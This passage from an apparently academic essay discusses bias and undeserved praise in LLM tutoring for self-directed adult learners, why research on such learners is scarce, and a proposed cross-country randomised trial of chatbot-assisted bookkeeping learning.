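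The opposite danger is undeserved approval. LLMs praise some students more and criticise their reasoning less, depending on how a prompt describes them. A learner with no other source of criticism could stop too early, but no study described here has measured this in people working alone. Also, if the chatbot taught Amina the wrong tax rule, it will probably accept her wrong answer when she asks it to check her accounts. An outside exam or a tax inspector would expose the mistake.

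### How much difference does a missing teacher make?

The lack of a teacher does not necessarily make bias worse. A learner who dislikes a chatbot's answers can switch to another, whereas a school student may have to use whatever the school bought. A bad mark from a chatbot at home does not keep anyone out of university. A syllabus also has a cultural orientation, and an adult may use a chatbot to learn what the local school left out. Teachers are also imperfect safeguards. In the Greek marking experiment, they corrected only about half of a plainly visible error.

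Self-directed learners often have other people to ask, as Brookfield stresses. Amina could show her accounts to a cousin who runs a shop. The risk is probably greatest for learners who know little about the subject and have nobody nearby who knows more. A free chatbot is also most valuable to these learners, so telling them to avoid it would be poor advice.

### Why the gap persists

Roe and Perkins's statement still seems to hold in a narrower form. Researchers have now measured parts of the problem, such as skewed university advice and poorer answers to less fluent English. But none of the studies described here follows people who choose their own goals and compares how well AI serves different groups of them. The Texas trial in which students taught themselves about LLMs for three days comes fairly close, but the researchers chose the topic and compared students by their skill with AI,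 not by language or culture.

Convenience probably explains much of why researchers study university students more than independent learners. University researchers can easily recruit their own students, who all take the same course and exam. Independent learners are hard to find, study different things, and often stop without telling anyone. Nobody is responsible for their results, and the EU's rules do not treat a language app that learners choose for themselves as high-risk.

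The division between two research fields may matter as much. Specialists in self-directed learning mostly study whether AI makes learners more independent or motivated, while specialists in bias mostly test models with invented users. Public collections of real chatbot conversations, such as those Zhou and colleagues used, could connect the two fields, but a conversation alone does not show who wrote it or what that person learned.

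### A study that would measure the effects

A suitable study would recruit adults who already want to learn the same broad skill, such as keeping accounts for a small business, and who are not taking a course in it. They could be Swahili speakers in Kenya, Bengali speakers in Bangladesh and English speakers in the United Kingdom. Each would choose their own goal within that skill. The study should include people who use only a phone and people who did not finish school, since trials of AI in education have tended to leave out both groups.

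The study would randomly assign learners within each country to one of three groups. The first group would use any resources except AI. The second would use an ordinary chatbot in any language they chose. The third would use the same chatbot, but it would be instructed to ask about local conditions, set the level based on the learner's answers, and suggest a way to check its claims without AI. The company providing the LLM would have to keep it unchanged throughout the study.

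The main result would be the amount by which the ordinary chatbot changes the gap between two countries:

change in gap = (B with chatbot − B without) − (A with chatbot − A without),

where each letter stands for a country's average score. If the chatbot raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations in the United Kingdom (B) and 0.2 in Kenya (A), both groups would have gained, but the gap would have widened by 0.2.

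A study would need about 400 learners in each of the nine combinations of country and method, or about 3,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size. This assumes a correlation of 0.7 between scores on the initial and final tests. If 30% of the learners dropped out, the study would have to start with about 5,100.

Measurements should follow the steps of the project:

- **Goal:** what learners planned before they got the tool, what they planned a week later, and whether local employers or shop owners consider the new plan useful.
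- **Resources:** the language, price and country of everything the tool recommended, and whether the learner could actually get it.
- **Plan:** how the level of the work compares with the learner's score on the first test.
- **Judgement:** the learner's estimate of their own final score, minus the real score.

*EduWild* (2026), which examines how chatbots set up by teachers fail in real use, includes definitions of three failures in chatbot conversations. A misjudged level is an explanation that is too hard or too easy for the ability the student has shown. A missed error is a student's mistake that the chatbot overlooks or approves, and a false error is a correct answer that it marks as wrong. Reviewers who speak the learner's language could count how often each occurs per hundred replies in each country.

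The final test should be taken without AI and have two parts. One would be a set of common questions, checked for any that are unfairly hard in one translation. The other would be a practical task, such as preparing a month's accounts for an invented local shop. Local bookkeepers would mark this task without knowing which method the learner had used.

Twelve weeks would be long enough for most people to finish a modest project or give up. A second test after six months would show what they remembered and whether they were still learning. The researchers should count everyone who started, because learners the tool serves badly may be the first to leave. They should also contact people as little as possible, since every reminder makes the learning less self-directed.

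Differences between countries could still have causes other than the chatbot's treatment of learners, such as slower connections. To separate these causes, the researchers could resend a sample of real questions to the chatbot, changing only the fluency of the English or the stated country. A cheaper first step would be to do this with conversations donated by a few hundred volunteers. This would show whether the effects found with invented users also appear in questions from people who are teaching themselves, although it could not show what anyone learned.
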